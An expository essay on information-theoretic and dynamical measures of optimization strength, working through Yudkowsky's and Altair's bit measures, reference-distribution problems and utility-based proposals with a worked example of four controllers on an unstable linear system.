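# Information-theoretic and dynamical measures of how strongly a system optimizes

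## What is being measured, and a small example to measure

Research on AI and agency often uses "optimization" broadly to mean steering a system toward some outcomes rather than others. A thermostat steers a room toward a temperature, and a chess program steers a game toward checkmate. It is not obvious what people are comparing when they call one such system a stronger optimizer than another.

Two heating systems each bring a room to 20 degrees. The first takes five minutes and runs on a timer. The second takes an hour, but it has a thermometer and reheats the room after somebody opens a window. If the day is mild and the room would have reached 20 degrees anyway, neither has done much. How strongly each system optimizes depends on whether strength means speed, recovery from disturbance, or how unlikely the result would be without heating.

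Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page from a group that works on the theory of agents, describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states, and adds that the field has no agreed definition, formal or intuitive. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares optimization to information, which was also a vague word until Claude Shannon measured it in bits, a scale that turned out to work in very different settings. The post suggests that optimization may have a similar scale and tries several candidates, but none meets its requirements.

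Most proposals belong to one of two families. The first counts information. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how improbable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been without an optimizer. Answering this requires a state ordering, which ranks states from worse to better without saying how much better, and a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without an optimizer. The answer is a number of bits of optimization. (Yudkowsky calls this "optimization power", but Dovetail uses that phrase for optimization per unit of time.) Other measures in this family measure how much a set of possibilities has shrunk. For example, if a ship could be anywhere in a bay before the pilot comes aboard and is always at the same pier afterwards, uncertainty about its position has fallen a great deal.

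The second family comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time by a fixed rule, and from control theory, the engineering of devices that keep such things in a desired state. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from a broad range of starting points to a small set of targets, despite disturbances along the way. This definition depends on the range of starting points and the size of the disturbances, not on how improbable the end state is. Related measures cover how fast errors shrink, or which states an agent could reach with the actions it has.

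### States, policies and attractors

A state is everything a model describes about a system at one moment. For the heated room, it may be just the temperature. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state the agent observes. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, write a controller's policy as a set of probabilities p(c|x), the chance that the controller takes action c when the system is in state x. This allows for random choices and faulty sensors. If these probabilities are the same for every x, the controller is open loop, like the heating timer or a hand brake, which is one of their examples. If they vary with x, it is closed loop, like the thermostat.

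Once the policy is fixed, the agent and world form one system that runs by itself, with each state leading to the next. Such a system may have an attractor, a set of states that it moves toward and then stays in, as a ball in a valley rolls to the bottom and rests there. The attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends up in the attractor.

Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on the most useful definition of an attractor some twenty years after the idea came into use, and proposed another. Under Milnor's definition, a closed set of states is an attractor if it meets two conditions. First, the starting points that approach it fill more than zero volume, so a random start has some chance of approaching it. Second, no smaller closed set attracts the same starting points, ignoring differences of zero volume.

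This definition does not require stability, which matters when measuring resistance to disturbance. One of Milnor's examples is a point moving on a circle by the rule "next θ = θ + 1 − cos θ". The point ends up at θ = 0 wherever it starts, but a nudge slightly past 0 sends it all the way round the circle before it comes back. Milnor's later lecture notes, *Attraction and Repulsion*, do require stability for the narrower notion of an "attracting set".

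### Bits, entropy and divergence

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible state, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a position is equally likely to be anywhere on the line from −1 to 1, and we record only which quarter of the line it is in. Each quarter then has probability 1/4.

The bit is the unit for how much somebody learns from an event. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and the news that the position is in the leftmost quarter carries 2. Entropy is the average of this quantity over the whole distribution:

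H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the four equal quarters it comes to 2 bits. It falls to 0 once the quarter is certain. (With natural logarithms in place of base 2 the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

Mutual information measures how much knowledge of one quantity lowers the entropy of another, on average:

I(X;C) = Σ p(x,c) log₂ [ p(x,c) / (p(x) p(c)) ]

A sensor that reports only whether the position is left or right of zero still leaves two quarters possible, so its reading shares 1 bit of mutual information with the quarter. A broken sensor's random readings share none. Touchette and Lloyd define an open-loop controller as one for which the mutual information I(X;C) is zero, and a closed-loop controller as one for which it is above zero.

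The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P departs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

If a controller always leaves the position in the same quarter, the KL divergence D(P‖Q) of the resulting distribution P from the even distribution Q is 2 bits. The reverse divergence, D(Q‖P), is infinite because Q gives positive probability to the other three quarters, which P rules out. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, and anyone who builds a measure on it has to specify which distribution comes first.

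None of these quantities depends on a goal. A controller that moves every starting position into the leftmost quarter lowers the entropy by 2 bits, whether or not anybody wanted the position there. A count of bits measures success only if somebody also specifies a target or an ordering of the states.

### The training process and the trained agent

The question "how strongly does this learning system optimize?" can be about the training process or the trained agent. The training process adjusts a neural network's weights, usually by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps that lower a measured error. The trained agent is the resulting policy. Each could count as an optimizer, and the two can differ in what they steer toward and how strongly.

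*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through options using an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense. A trained network may or may not be one, and if it is, its objective may differ from the one used in training. In one example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its behavior in training is consistent with both. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to go to red things would navigate competently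 to the furniture.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) questions whether the definition should rest on internal search, since that leaves out thermostats and plants. Demski prefers to separate selection from control. A selection process can try many candidates and only its final output counts, whereas a controller gets one path through the world and every step counts.

A selection process chooses from an explicit set of candidates, so an observer can measure it by comparing its output with a random draw from that set. To measure a controller, the observer has to decide what would have happened without it, and different observers will decide differently. Training is mostly selection, but it often produces a controller.

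Demski acknowledges that the distinction between selection and control is not sharp. A search that chooses its next candidate cleverly is itself exercising control, and each trial uses resources. At the end of the essay, Demski suspects that the distinction may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. That would not be a serious problem for a theory of measurement, since one could then analyse a training run as either selection or control.

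### Four controllers

The following system is small enough to work through by hand. A position x on a line doubles at every step, and an agent adds a push u:

next x = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1

The goal is x = 0. Without a push, any error doubles at each step. Control theorists study systems of this type as a basic unstable case. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) treats a version in which the multiplier can be any number 1 or greater and random noise disturbs every step. Here the multiplier is 2 and there is no noise.

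The limit on the push is also realistic. *Analytical Volume Analysis for the Finite-time Controllable Region* (2022) notes that many engineering systems have bounded inputs, and rescales the bound to 1. In this system, doubling moves the position from x = 1 to 2, and the largest push only brings it back to 1. If the position starts any farther out, it moves away whatever the agent does.

States nearer to zero rank higher, except that all distances below 1/16 count as 1/16. Without this floor, a controller that lands exactly on zero would have an infinite score in bits, because that outcome has probability zero under any smooth reference distribution. The floor also prevents a controller's score from rising forever as it keeps halving an error that is already negligible.

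Four agents act on this system. Each computes a push from the current position. If the formula gives a number outside the limits, the agent uses the nearest limit instead, which is called clipping. The table lists the first three positions after a start at 0.2 and after a start at 0.75.

| Controller | Push, before clipping | From 0.2 | From 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2x | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
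| B | −1.5x | 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| C | −2x if x is within 1/4 of zero, otherwise no push | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 3, 6 |
| D | −1.5x + 0.25 | 0.35, 0.425, 0.4625 | 0.625, 0.5625, 0.53125 |

Controller A cancels the whole error in one step, or as much of it as the push limit allows. B halves the error at each step, except far from 0, where the same limit prevents it. C acts like A near 0 and does nothing elsewhere. D works like B, but it halves the distance to 0.5 instead of the distance to the goal at 0. The same rule therefore moves the position closer to the goal when it starts at 0.75 and further away when it starts at 0.2.

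None of the four agents is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because each is a one-line formula that does no search. All four are controllers in Demski's sense. Both families of measures apply to them, because the measures depend on where the position goes, not on how the agent computes its push.

The example can also include a training process. Suppose a learning algorithm tries different values of k in the rule u = −kx and keeps whichever leaves the smallest errors. A is the rule with k = 2, and B is the rule with k = 1.5. The state of the training process is k, and its trajectory is a series of values of k, whereas the state that the trained agent steers is the position x. An algorithm that stopped at B would have missed the quickest rule, but how well it searched over k is a separate question from how strongly B controls x.

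Which of the four is the strongest optimizer? A seems the strongest because it is never slower than the others at reaching zero, but an observer who saw only starts near zero could not tell it from C. Starting from 0.2, B is level with A after two steps because of the floor of 1/16. D is harder to rank because it fails at the stated goal but acts with as much skill as B.

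## Counting how improbable the outcome was

In his September 2008 post *Optimization*, Yudkowsky uses a Toyota Corolla to illustrate that most ways of putting things together are useless. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the other arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle, and most of those that were would suit a driver less well. A process that finds an arrangement this good is very unlikely to have picked it at random, and Yudkowsky's measure expresses that improbability as a number.

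With a finite list of outcomes, the calculation is a matter of counting. Take the outcome that the process achieved, collect every outcome that ranks equal to it or higher, and divide by the total:

bits of optimization = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

If an agent achieves the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight (1/4) are at least as good as the one achieved, so the agent scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. A score of 20 bits means that only about one in a million outcomes is at least as good.

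Counting gives every outcome the same weight. If some outcomes are likelier than others without an optimizer, a probability under the reference distribution replaces the share of outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses this version even for finite lists because the result is easy to interpret. For example, 2 bits means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four. An action with several possible outcomes gets the average of their bits, weighted by how likely the action makes each one.

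The measure uses the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, not the probability of that exact outcome. Suppose somebody flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible. Each of the eight sequences has probability 1/8, but only three heads scores 3 bits. Two heads scores 1 bit, because half of all sequences have two or more heads. One head scores 0.19 bits, because seven of the eight sequences have at least one.

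Yudkowsky also wanted the number to serve as evidence of an optimizer. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, it is the surprise an observer should feel if they assume no optimizer is present, so a high score suggests there is one. A commenter rightly objected to this inference, which also requires some idea of what scores optimizers get. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though the chance of doing so well by luck was only 1 in 1,024.

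### Altair's version for systems that change over time

Alex Altair, a researcher on the theory of agents, adapted the measure to dynamical systems. In his version, the ordering of states does not have to reflect anyone's preferences. As Dovetail's page *Order-theoretic optimization* points out, a system can optimize without containing an optimizer whose preferences could rank the states. In one of Altair's examples, a space probe rolls to the bottom of a crater, and lower positions rank higher in the ordering.

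Let pₓ be the probability, under the reference distribution, of a state at least as good as x. The absolute optimization of x is

Ω_abs(x) = log₂ (1 / pₓ)

This is Yudkowsky's quantity, applied to the state at any moment and not only to a final outcome. A state in the middle of the ordering already has 1 bit, so a positive score does not show that anything has happened. Altair therefore expects to rely more on relative optimization, the change between an earlier state x and a later state y:

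Ω(y|x) = Ω_abs(y) − Ω_abs(x) = log₂ (pₓ / p_y)

It is zero if the system stays where it is and negative if the system moves down the ordering. It depends only on where the system starts and ends, because gains and losses along the way cancel.

A state's score also doesn't reflect what the state is about to lead to. Altair imagines a rocket that will carry rock samples home from another planet, with an ordering that ranks states only by whether the samples are safe on Earth. A state in which the samples are in a rocket ready for launch then scores no better than one in which they were lost in an explosion. An agent that prepares for years and then acts quickly will look idle for almost the whole period.

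Some systems climb an ordering by default. To allow for that, Altair defines counterfactual optimization, which subtracts the typical gain. If fᵗ(x) is the state that the system reaches from x after time t, then

Ω_cf(x, t) = Ω(fᵗ(x)|x) − average of Ω(fᵗ(x′)|x′) over a set of starting states x′

Altair's optimization power is relative optimization divided by the time taken:

P(x, t) = Ω(fᵗ(x)|x) / t

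The choice of t can change this figure a lot. With the reference distribution used below, controller A goes from 2.32 bits at a starting point of 0.2 to 4 bits in one step, and can gain no more after that. Its power is 1.68 bits per step over one step and 0.17 over ten.

### The four controllers in bits

Suppose the starting position is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, and the reference distribution is the same. The share of positions within distance d of zero is then d, so a position at distance d scores −log₂ d bits, which is 1 bit at 1/2 and 2 bits at 1/4. The floor at 1/16 caps the score at 4 bits. Any position farther out than 1 scores 0 because every position in the reference distribution is at least as good.

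Controller C is the easiest to work out. It acts only within 1/4 of zero, and a quarter of the starting positions are there. C sends those to zero in one step, where they earn 4 bits. From any other start it does nothing, so the distance doubles at each step and is more than 1 after two steps, which earns 0. The average is

(1/4 × 4) + (3/4 × 0) = 1 bit

and it stays at 1 bit from then on.

For A, half of the starting positions reach zero in one step. The push limit stops the other half short of zero, leaving them spread evenly over distances from 0 to 1, like the original starts. After two steps, three quarters are at zero and the remaining quarter is again spread evenly. An evenly spread position averages 1.35 bits, so A's score is (3/4 × 4) + (1/4 × 1.35) = 3.34. A similar calculation for the other two gives this table.

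| Controller | Average bits after two steps | Average bits in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.34 | 4 |
| B | 2.77 | 4 |
| C | 1.00 | 1 |
| D | 1.46 | 1 |

A and B look the same in the long run because both bring practically every starting point within the floor. D does better at two steps than later because some of its trajectories pass close to zero on their way to 0.5.

A score of 1 bit also looks better than it is, because the starting positions already averaged 1.35 bits before anybody pushed. In the long run, C and D both score 1 bit, so both have a relative optimization of −0.35. Their averages are the same even though C rescues a quarter of the starts and lets the rest escape, while D moves nearly everything to a mediocre position.

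*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that the moment of measurement is a free choice, as the change in D's score illustrates. Averaging over the whole trajectory can't avoid the choice, because an ordering alone has no numbers to average. It also can't compare an agent that is equally likely to get the best or third-best outcome with one that is equally likely to get the second- or fourth-best. Converting ranks into bits supplies numbers, but they come from the reference distribution. In the table, moving from 1/4 to 1/8 counts as much as moving from 1 to 1/2 only because of how common those distances are. The post concludes that comparing agents in this way amounts to maximizing a reward, and that an ordering alone is probably not much use. On averaging, Altair's answer is that a measurement should never add up the trajectory, since only the later state matters.

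### Choosing the reference distribution

The uniform distribution in the example describes an observer who knows nothing about where the position will end up. It does not describe what would happen without a controller, when the position would double at every step. After two steps without a push, the positions would be spread over −4 to 4. If that is the reference, each of A's outcomes becomes four times less probable and A's score rises from 3.34 to 5.34 bits. After ten steps the score is about 14 bits. By then A has almost always reached zero and stopped pushing, but its score still rises by one bit at every step because the range of uncontrolled positions keeps doubling.

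Neither reference is wrong, but they answer different questions, and a score means little unless its author states which one was in use.

*Meaning and Agency* (Demski, 2023) raises a harder problem about reference distributions that describe the world without the agent. It uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. To score the friend's driving, one would compare it with turning at random at each junction, but the visitor's beliefs do not contain that baseline because they include a competent driver. The reference distribution must leave out the driver and keep everything else. Demski suspects that any general recipe for doing this would first need a way to detect agents, in which case the measure could be used to check a suspected agent but not to find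 one.

Altair replied that people do this sort of forgetting all the time, for example when they judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the same situation. Altair also suggested averaging over every possible trajectory of the system, which would include the suspected optimizer but dilute its effect with the other trajectories. Demski agreed that people can often forget in this way but still doubted that the idea has a satisfying mathematical version without an agent detector.

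If the possible trajectories differ only in starting position, A is compared only with itself, so its counterfactual optimization averages zero however good it is. To avoid this, the set of starting states has to include worlds with other controllers. If all four controllers are equally likely, the long-run average is 2.5 bits, so A and B score +1.5 and C and D score −1.5. Adding 96 controllers that never push lowers the average to 0.1 bits and raises A's score to 3.9. The score therefore still depends on which alternatives someone chooses to include, just as it would depend on a choice of reference distribution.

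*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests a more practical approach: comparing against a fixed reference agent, such as one that always takes a "null action". Running this agent from the same starting states gives a reference distribution for each time step. Two people who agree on the reference agent will get the same score, though this does not show that any one baseline is the natural one.

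### An observer who knows everything

Some critics think a reference distribution is unfit to measure a fact about the world because it describes somebody's expectations. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that learning how an agent works seems to make it less of an optimizer. A programmer who writes an optimization algorithm knows where it will end up, so the result is no surprise. Altair answered that the relevant surprise is that of somebody who assumes there is no optimizer, whatever the programmer believes. Baker still objected that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer!" and asked why optimization should be defined by how well a hypothesis predicts the world when nobody would define an atom that way. Altair replied that the number is not meant as a definition, just as "object" does not mean "a thing with length" even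 though an object has a length. Optimization is a system's state moving up an ordering, and the bits measure how much of it took place.

Another reply uses the example of a robot that tidies rooms. Its owner gives the room a 1/2048 probability of ending up tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. Watching the robot or reading its code does not change the score, because the probability is for a room without the robot. The score rises if the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy. Someone who distrusts counterfactuals can instead run an experiment by setting up the same messy room twice, with and without the robot, and recording what happens.

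This reply covers knowledge of the robot, but complete knowledge of the room causes a different problem. An observer who knew everything would assign a probability of either 0 or 1 to the room being tidy without the robot, so the robot would score either infinitely many bits or none. The controllers have the same problem. From a known start of 0.2, an unpushed position is at exactly 0.8 after two steps, so anything closer to zero has probability 0. The scores in the table are finite only because the start is uncertain. A finite, nonzero score therefore needs some variation in the baseline, either from the observer's ignorance or from real differences between runs.

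### Improbable but easy

Another commenter on the same post imagines two buttons, one that brings about the possible world the agent ranks highest and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits because the measure depends only on the outcome, not on how hard it was to achieve. Getting a taco is also easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so an agent's score can depend mostly on its surroundings.

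A better reference distribution helps in the button example. If the baseline is an agent that presses a button at random, the best world has probability 1/2, so choosing it counts as 1 bit of optimization. But the baseline now contains all the information about what is easy in this situation. The commenter anticipated this fix and thought that finding the right default distribution was more or less the whole problem.

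Shane Legg, who had worked on defining machine intelligence, raised a related objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Optimization*. A tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible. Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the point closest to the origin, which gets no harder with more dimensions even though the number of bits keeps growing. A very simple program could therefore get an enormous score, and Legg did not think anybody would call it a powerful mind.

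Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization goes into solving it, and how much intelligence the solver uses. Once Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, existed, its programmers could win a game by pressing a button, but Deep Blue still had to steer each game to a win. The fair comparison is therefore between Kasparov and Deep Blue, not Kasparov and the button press.

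That is a reasonable way to use the word "optimization", but it means accepting Legg's point about minds. A comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compares two programs. One solves x + y = z for y. The other finds values that make a logical formula true, a problem with no known method that is fast in every case. If the problem sizes are chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either task, the two programs get the same number of bits, although the second is far more capable.

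Armstrong had two complaints. A definition in terms of "a million random tries" does not specify what a random try is, which is the problem of the reference distribution again. It also measures how hard a solution would be to come up with, but not how good the solution is. An AI whose solution is 10,000 bits harder to find than a human's, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. One commenter saw this second property as a strength. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, a single bit gets an agent there, and another hundred bits add almost nothing because the problem has little room for improvement, not because the agent is at fault. This defends the measure as a count of improbability, but anyone worried about consequences still needs to know how much better each outcome is, which some later measures take into account.

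### Whether to divide by resources

Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by dividing the bits of optimization by the resources used. Evolution produces highly improbable designs, but he calls it stupid by human standards because it needs so much time and material.

Tim Tyler, who commented on both Yudkowsky's and Armstrong's posts, thought that leaving resources out of the basic measure was a serious fault. With no limit on time or memory, exhaustive search gets the highest score. Armstrong replied that limits enter indirectly. If an AI's search would take a thousand years but somebody is going to destroy it after one, it achieves nothing, so it scores nothing. Tyler answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it still get different scores, so the limits have to be specified. They disagreed less than it seemed, because Armstrong agreed that the score belongs to a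 whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, and not to an abstract algorithm.

Dividing by resources also requires choosing which resource to count, a choice that the undivided score at least leaves visible. From a start at 0.2, A pushes once with a force of 0.4, while B pushes with 0.3, then 0.15, then 0.075 and so on, for a total of 0.6. Both end with 4 bits, so A is more efficient if the resource is the total push. In many engineering problems, though, resource use grows with the square of the push. A then uses 0.16 and B only 0.12, so B is more efficient.

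### A goal chosen after the fact

All of this takes the ordering of states as given. But one could rank whatever state a system ended up in as the best and conclude that the system is a very strong optimizer. When there are many possible states, the probability of reaching that exact one is tiny, so the score is very high. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* says this isn't a serious challenge, but that a good definition should clear it up.

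Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* uses an analogy to coin flips. A fair coin gives 20 heads in a row with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. Any particular jumbled sequence of 20 flips is equally improbable, but only the run of heads makes people suspicious, because it has a plausible rival explanation. Suppose an observer initially assigns a probability of 0.999 to a fair coin and 0.0001 to one that always lands heads. The second coin is certain to give 20 heads, so by Bayes' theorem, seeing them makes it about a hundred times likelier than the fair one. For a jumbled sequence, the rival explanation would be a coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence. With about a million possible sequences, the prior probability of a coin rigged for this one is small enough to cancel out its perfect fit.

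The hypothesis that a system was heading for exactly this arrangement of its particles fits the outcome perfectly, but it is one of a vast number of equally detailed hypotheses. To compare hypotheses in general, Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Goals with shorter descriptions get a higher prior probability. Yudkowsky had similarly argued, in terms of message length, that attributing a goal to a system is worthwhile only if describing the goal, and then the events in light of it, takes less space than describing the events directly. An arbitrary end state fails this test because describing it as a goal takes as long as describing it as a result.

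This rules out the absurd goals but can leave more than one. "Close to 0.5" is about as short a description as "close to 0". If positions near 0.5 rank highest, with the same floor of 1/16, then D scores 4 bits in the long run, as many as A scores for reaching zero. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that the best and worst solutions to a problem tend, under certain conditions, to be simple, and that coincidences among such extremes are likelier than a purely random model would suggest. The first claim fits Altair's expectation that optimized states look simple. The second suggests that one simple end state may be the optimum for several goals, in which case an observer cannot tell from the state which goal the system was pursuing. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general, so in practice people have to work with a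 short list of plausible goals.

### What it takes to compute the score

Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Measuring Optimization Power* that nobody can calculate the exact number for most real problems, and offered it as an ideal to approximate. Estimating it for a trained agent requires a goal, a baseline policy and many runs.

The goal has to rank any two outcomes that might occur. If the goal is unknown, the experimenter can infer it from some of the agent's behavior and then measure the bits of optimization on the rest. Using the same behavior for both would again let the behavior being scored determine the goal. The baseline policy might take no action, choose actions at random, or be the same network before training. Each gives a different reference distribution, and so a different score.

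The experimenter then runs the baseline N times from the same range of starts and counts the runs, m, that do at least as well as the agent. The estimate is log₂(N/m) bits. This works well for small scores. A 4-bit outcome turns up about once in 16 baseline runs, so 1,600 runs would give around 100 such outcomes and an estimate accurate to within about 0.15 bits.

The number of baseline runs needed doubles with each additional bit, because an outcome worth k bits occurs only about once in 2ᵏ runs. Seeing a 20-bit outcome once takes about a million runs, and a 40-bit outcome takes about a trillion. If none of N baseline runs matches the agent, the experimenter learns only that the score is probably above roughly log₂ N. After a million runs, an agent worth 25 bits and one worth 250 would most likely both be scored as "more than about 20".

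## Bits when some outcomes are much better than others

An ordering of states cannot determine which of two gambles (actions with uncertain outcomes) is better, because it doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair concludes that numerical values belong to the theory of agents, which have to choose between gambles, and not to the theory of optimization. Gradient descent moves downhill without ever comparing two gambles. But anyone who averages an agent's bits over several possible outcomes is already comparing gambles, and is treating the bits as a measure of how good each outcome is.

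The missing numbers usually come from a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Expected utility is the average of those values, weighted by probability. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the standard justification. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if they were maximizing expected utility for some utility function.

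### Where bits and expected utility disagree

Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. A steady agent always gets the middle one, while a gambler gets the worst or the best with equal probability.

| | Utility | Bits, uniform reference | Bits, reference 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 | 1.32 |
| Best outcome | 4 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
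| Steady agent's average | 3 | 0.58 | 1.32 |
| Gambler's average | 2 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The steady agent has higher expected utility, but the gambler scores more bits under a uniform reference distribution. If the reference distribution instead gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, the steady agent scores more bits.

The reversal happens because averaging bits amounts to using a different utility function, built from the reference probabilities. The middle outcome is 75% of the way from worst to best in utility, but in bits it is 37% of the way under the uniform reference and 87% under the other. Neither reference depends on the utilities, so the agreement in the last column is a coincidence.

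The same problem arises with controllers C and D from the earlier example, which both average 1 bit in the long run. If utility is minus the distance from zero, D is far better, because it settles at a distance of 0.5 while most of C's positions move away from zero without limit. If only positions within 1/16 of zero have any value, C is better, because it succeeds from a quarter of the starting positions and D from almost none.

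### The arbitrary zero and scale

Utilities are hard to put into the formula because they have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of the agent's choices. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 therefore describe the same preferences as 100, 130 and 140, and a measure of optimization should give both the same value.

Altair's first proposed measure, from 2012, fails this test. Adapted to a single action, it divides the gain in expected utility by the expected utility under the reference distribution. With a uniform reference, the steady agent improves on the default by 29% if the utilities are 0, 3 and 4, but by only 5% if they are 100, 130 and 140.

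*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to avoid this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. The score is minus the logarithm of the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits. Because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, the middle outcome scores 0, the same as the worst, and the gambler again scores higher.

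Another reason the post rejects this version is that the score depends on a worst outcome that may never happen. It argues that adding an imaginary catastrophe with probability zero can make the score arbitrarily low. But adding an outcome with utility −1,000 raises the scores for the middle and best outcomes to 0.58 and 1.58, the values that a bare ranking gives. A different form of the objection still holds, because utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are practically equal next to −1,000, so an event that cannot happen removes the information the utilities were supposed to add.

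### What six requirements leave over

A sequel to that post, published in August 2023, lists conditions that a good measure should satisfy. Let p be the reference distribution, pₐ the distribution of outcomes after action a, and u the utility function.

1. Small changes in p, pₐ or u make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to u leaves the score unchanged.
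4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility where it was under p.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. If chance decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities. The post calls this convex-linearity.

An informal seventh requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it should provide information that expected utility does not.

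The sequel's Proposition 1 shows that the first six requirements leave very little room for the seventh. A measure satisfies all six only if it has the form

score = (expected utility under pₐ − expected utility under p) / s

where s is a positive scale that varies continuously with p and u, grows in proportion to u, and does not depend on the action.

The proof starts from convex-linearity, which means that an action's score is the average of some number f(x) attached to each outcome x. By the fifth requirement, averaging f must rank all gambles exactly as averaging u does, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem f and u can differ only in zero point and scale. The fourth requirement fixes the zero point by making f average zero under p. This leaves only the scale, and the second and third requirements ensure that the result doesn't depend on which version of u we choose.

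Many scales are possible. A commenter on the earlier post suggested counting standard deviations of utility under the reference distribution, which gives the steady agent 0.39 and the gambler −0.20. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes gives 0.17 and −0.08. But once p and u are fixed, every scale ranks actions in the same order as expected utility.

The sequel treats this as moderately strong evidence against finding such a measure, but not as proof that none exists. A scale that depends on p and u in some subtle way might still be interesting. The sequel also considers that the whole project may be misguided, either because utility functions are already the right measure of optimization or because, as Altair argues, they have nothing to do with it. It covers only single actions. Shannon required the information in two independent events to add up, and a similar rule for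 sequences of actions might yield new results.

One commenter questioned the fourth and fifth requirements. For someone who wants money, a menial job may pay more than an armed robbery, but getting away with the robbery could take more optimization. The reply was that this objection is reasonable if the measure should reflect how hard an outcome is to achieve, but the requirements count only useful optimization. The choice behind the impossibility result seems to me to be whether to measure improbability, as Yudkowsky's bits do, or benefit, as these requirements require.

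### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, suggested giving up convex-linearity. Garrabrant's measure starts from a "disturbance", the amount by which an action changes the distribution of outcomes, whether or not the change is useful. The score is the smallest disturbance that would do at least as well as the agent did. With KL divergence as the disturbance, it is

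score = smallest D(p‖q), over all distributions q with expected utility at least as high as under pₐ

In the three-outcome example, the steady agent's expected utility is 3. The smallest change from a uniform reference that achieves this gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and measures 0.14 bits. The steady agent made a much bigger change by ruling out two outcomes altogether, but it still scores only 0.14 bits.

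The gambler does worse than the default, so this formula gives it zero. For such cases, the sequel adds a negative part that measures the smallest change to the agent's own distribution that would restore the default expected utility. The gambler then scores −0.02 bits. The combined measure satisfies the first five requirements, so it always ranks actions as expected utility does, but its numbers are no longer a simple rescaling.

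If the measure is not convex-linear, an observer cannot say how many bits to assign to a single outcome without knowing what else might have happened. The distribution q may also be one that no available action could produce.

The order of the distributions in the divergence causes a further problem. An agent certain to get the best outcome scores infinity, whether it had three alternatives or a million, because p allows outcomes that the agent rules out. The reverse order, D(q‖p), would give 1.58 bits for the best of three equally likely outcomes and about 20 for the best of a million. (Researchers usually use that order to track how far training has moved a language model from its starting point.)

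### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) gives a different way to convert utilities to bits. An efficient code gives likelier states shorter descriptions, with a state x of probability P(x) taking −log₂ P(x) bits. Someone who expects to see a finished house would choose a code in which a house has a shorter description than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

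Any utility function on a finite set of outcomes can supply the code. Set

P(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

where α is any positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description length of x is then log₂ Z − αu(x). Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, minimizing the average description length is the same as maximizing expected utility.

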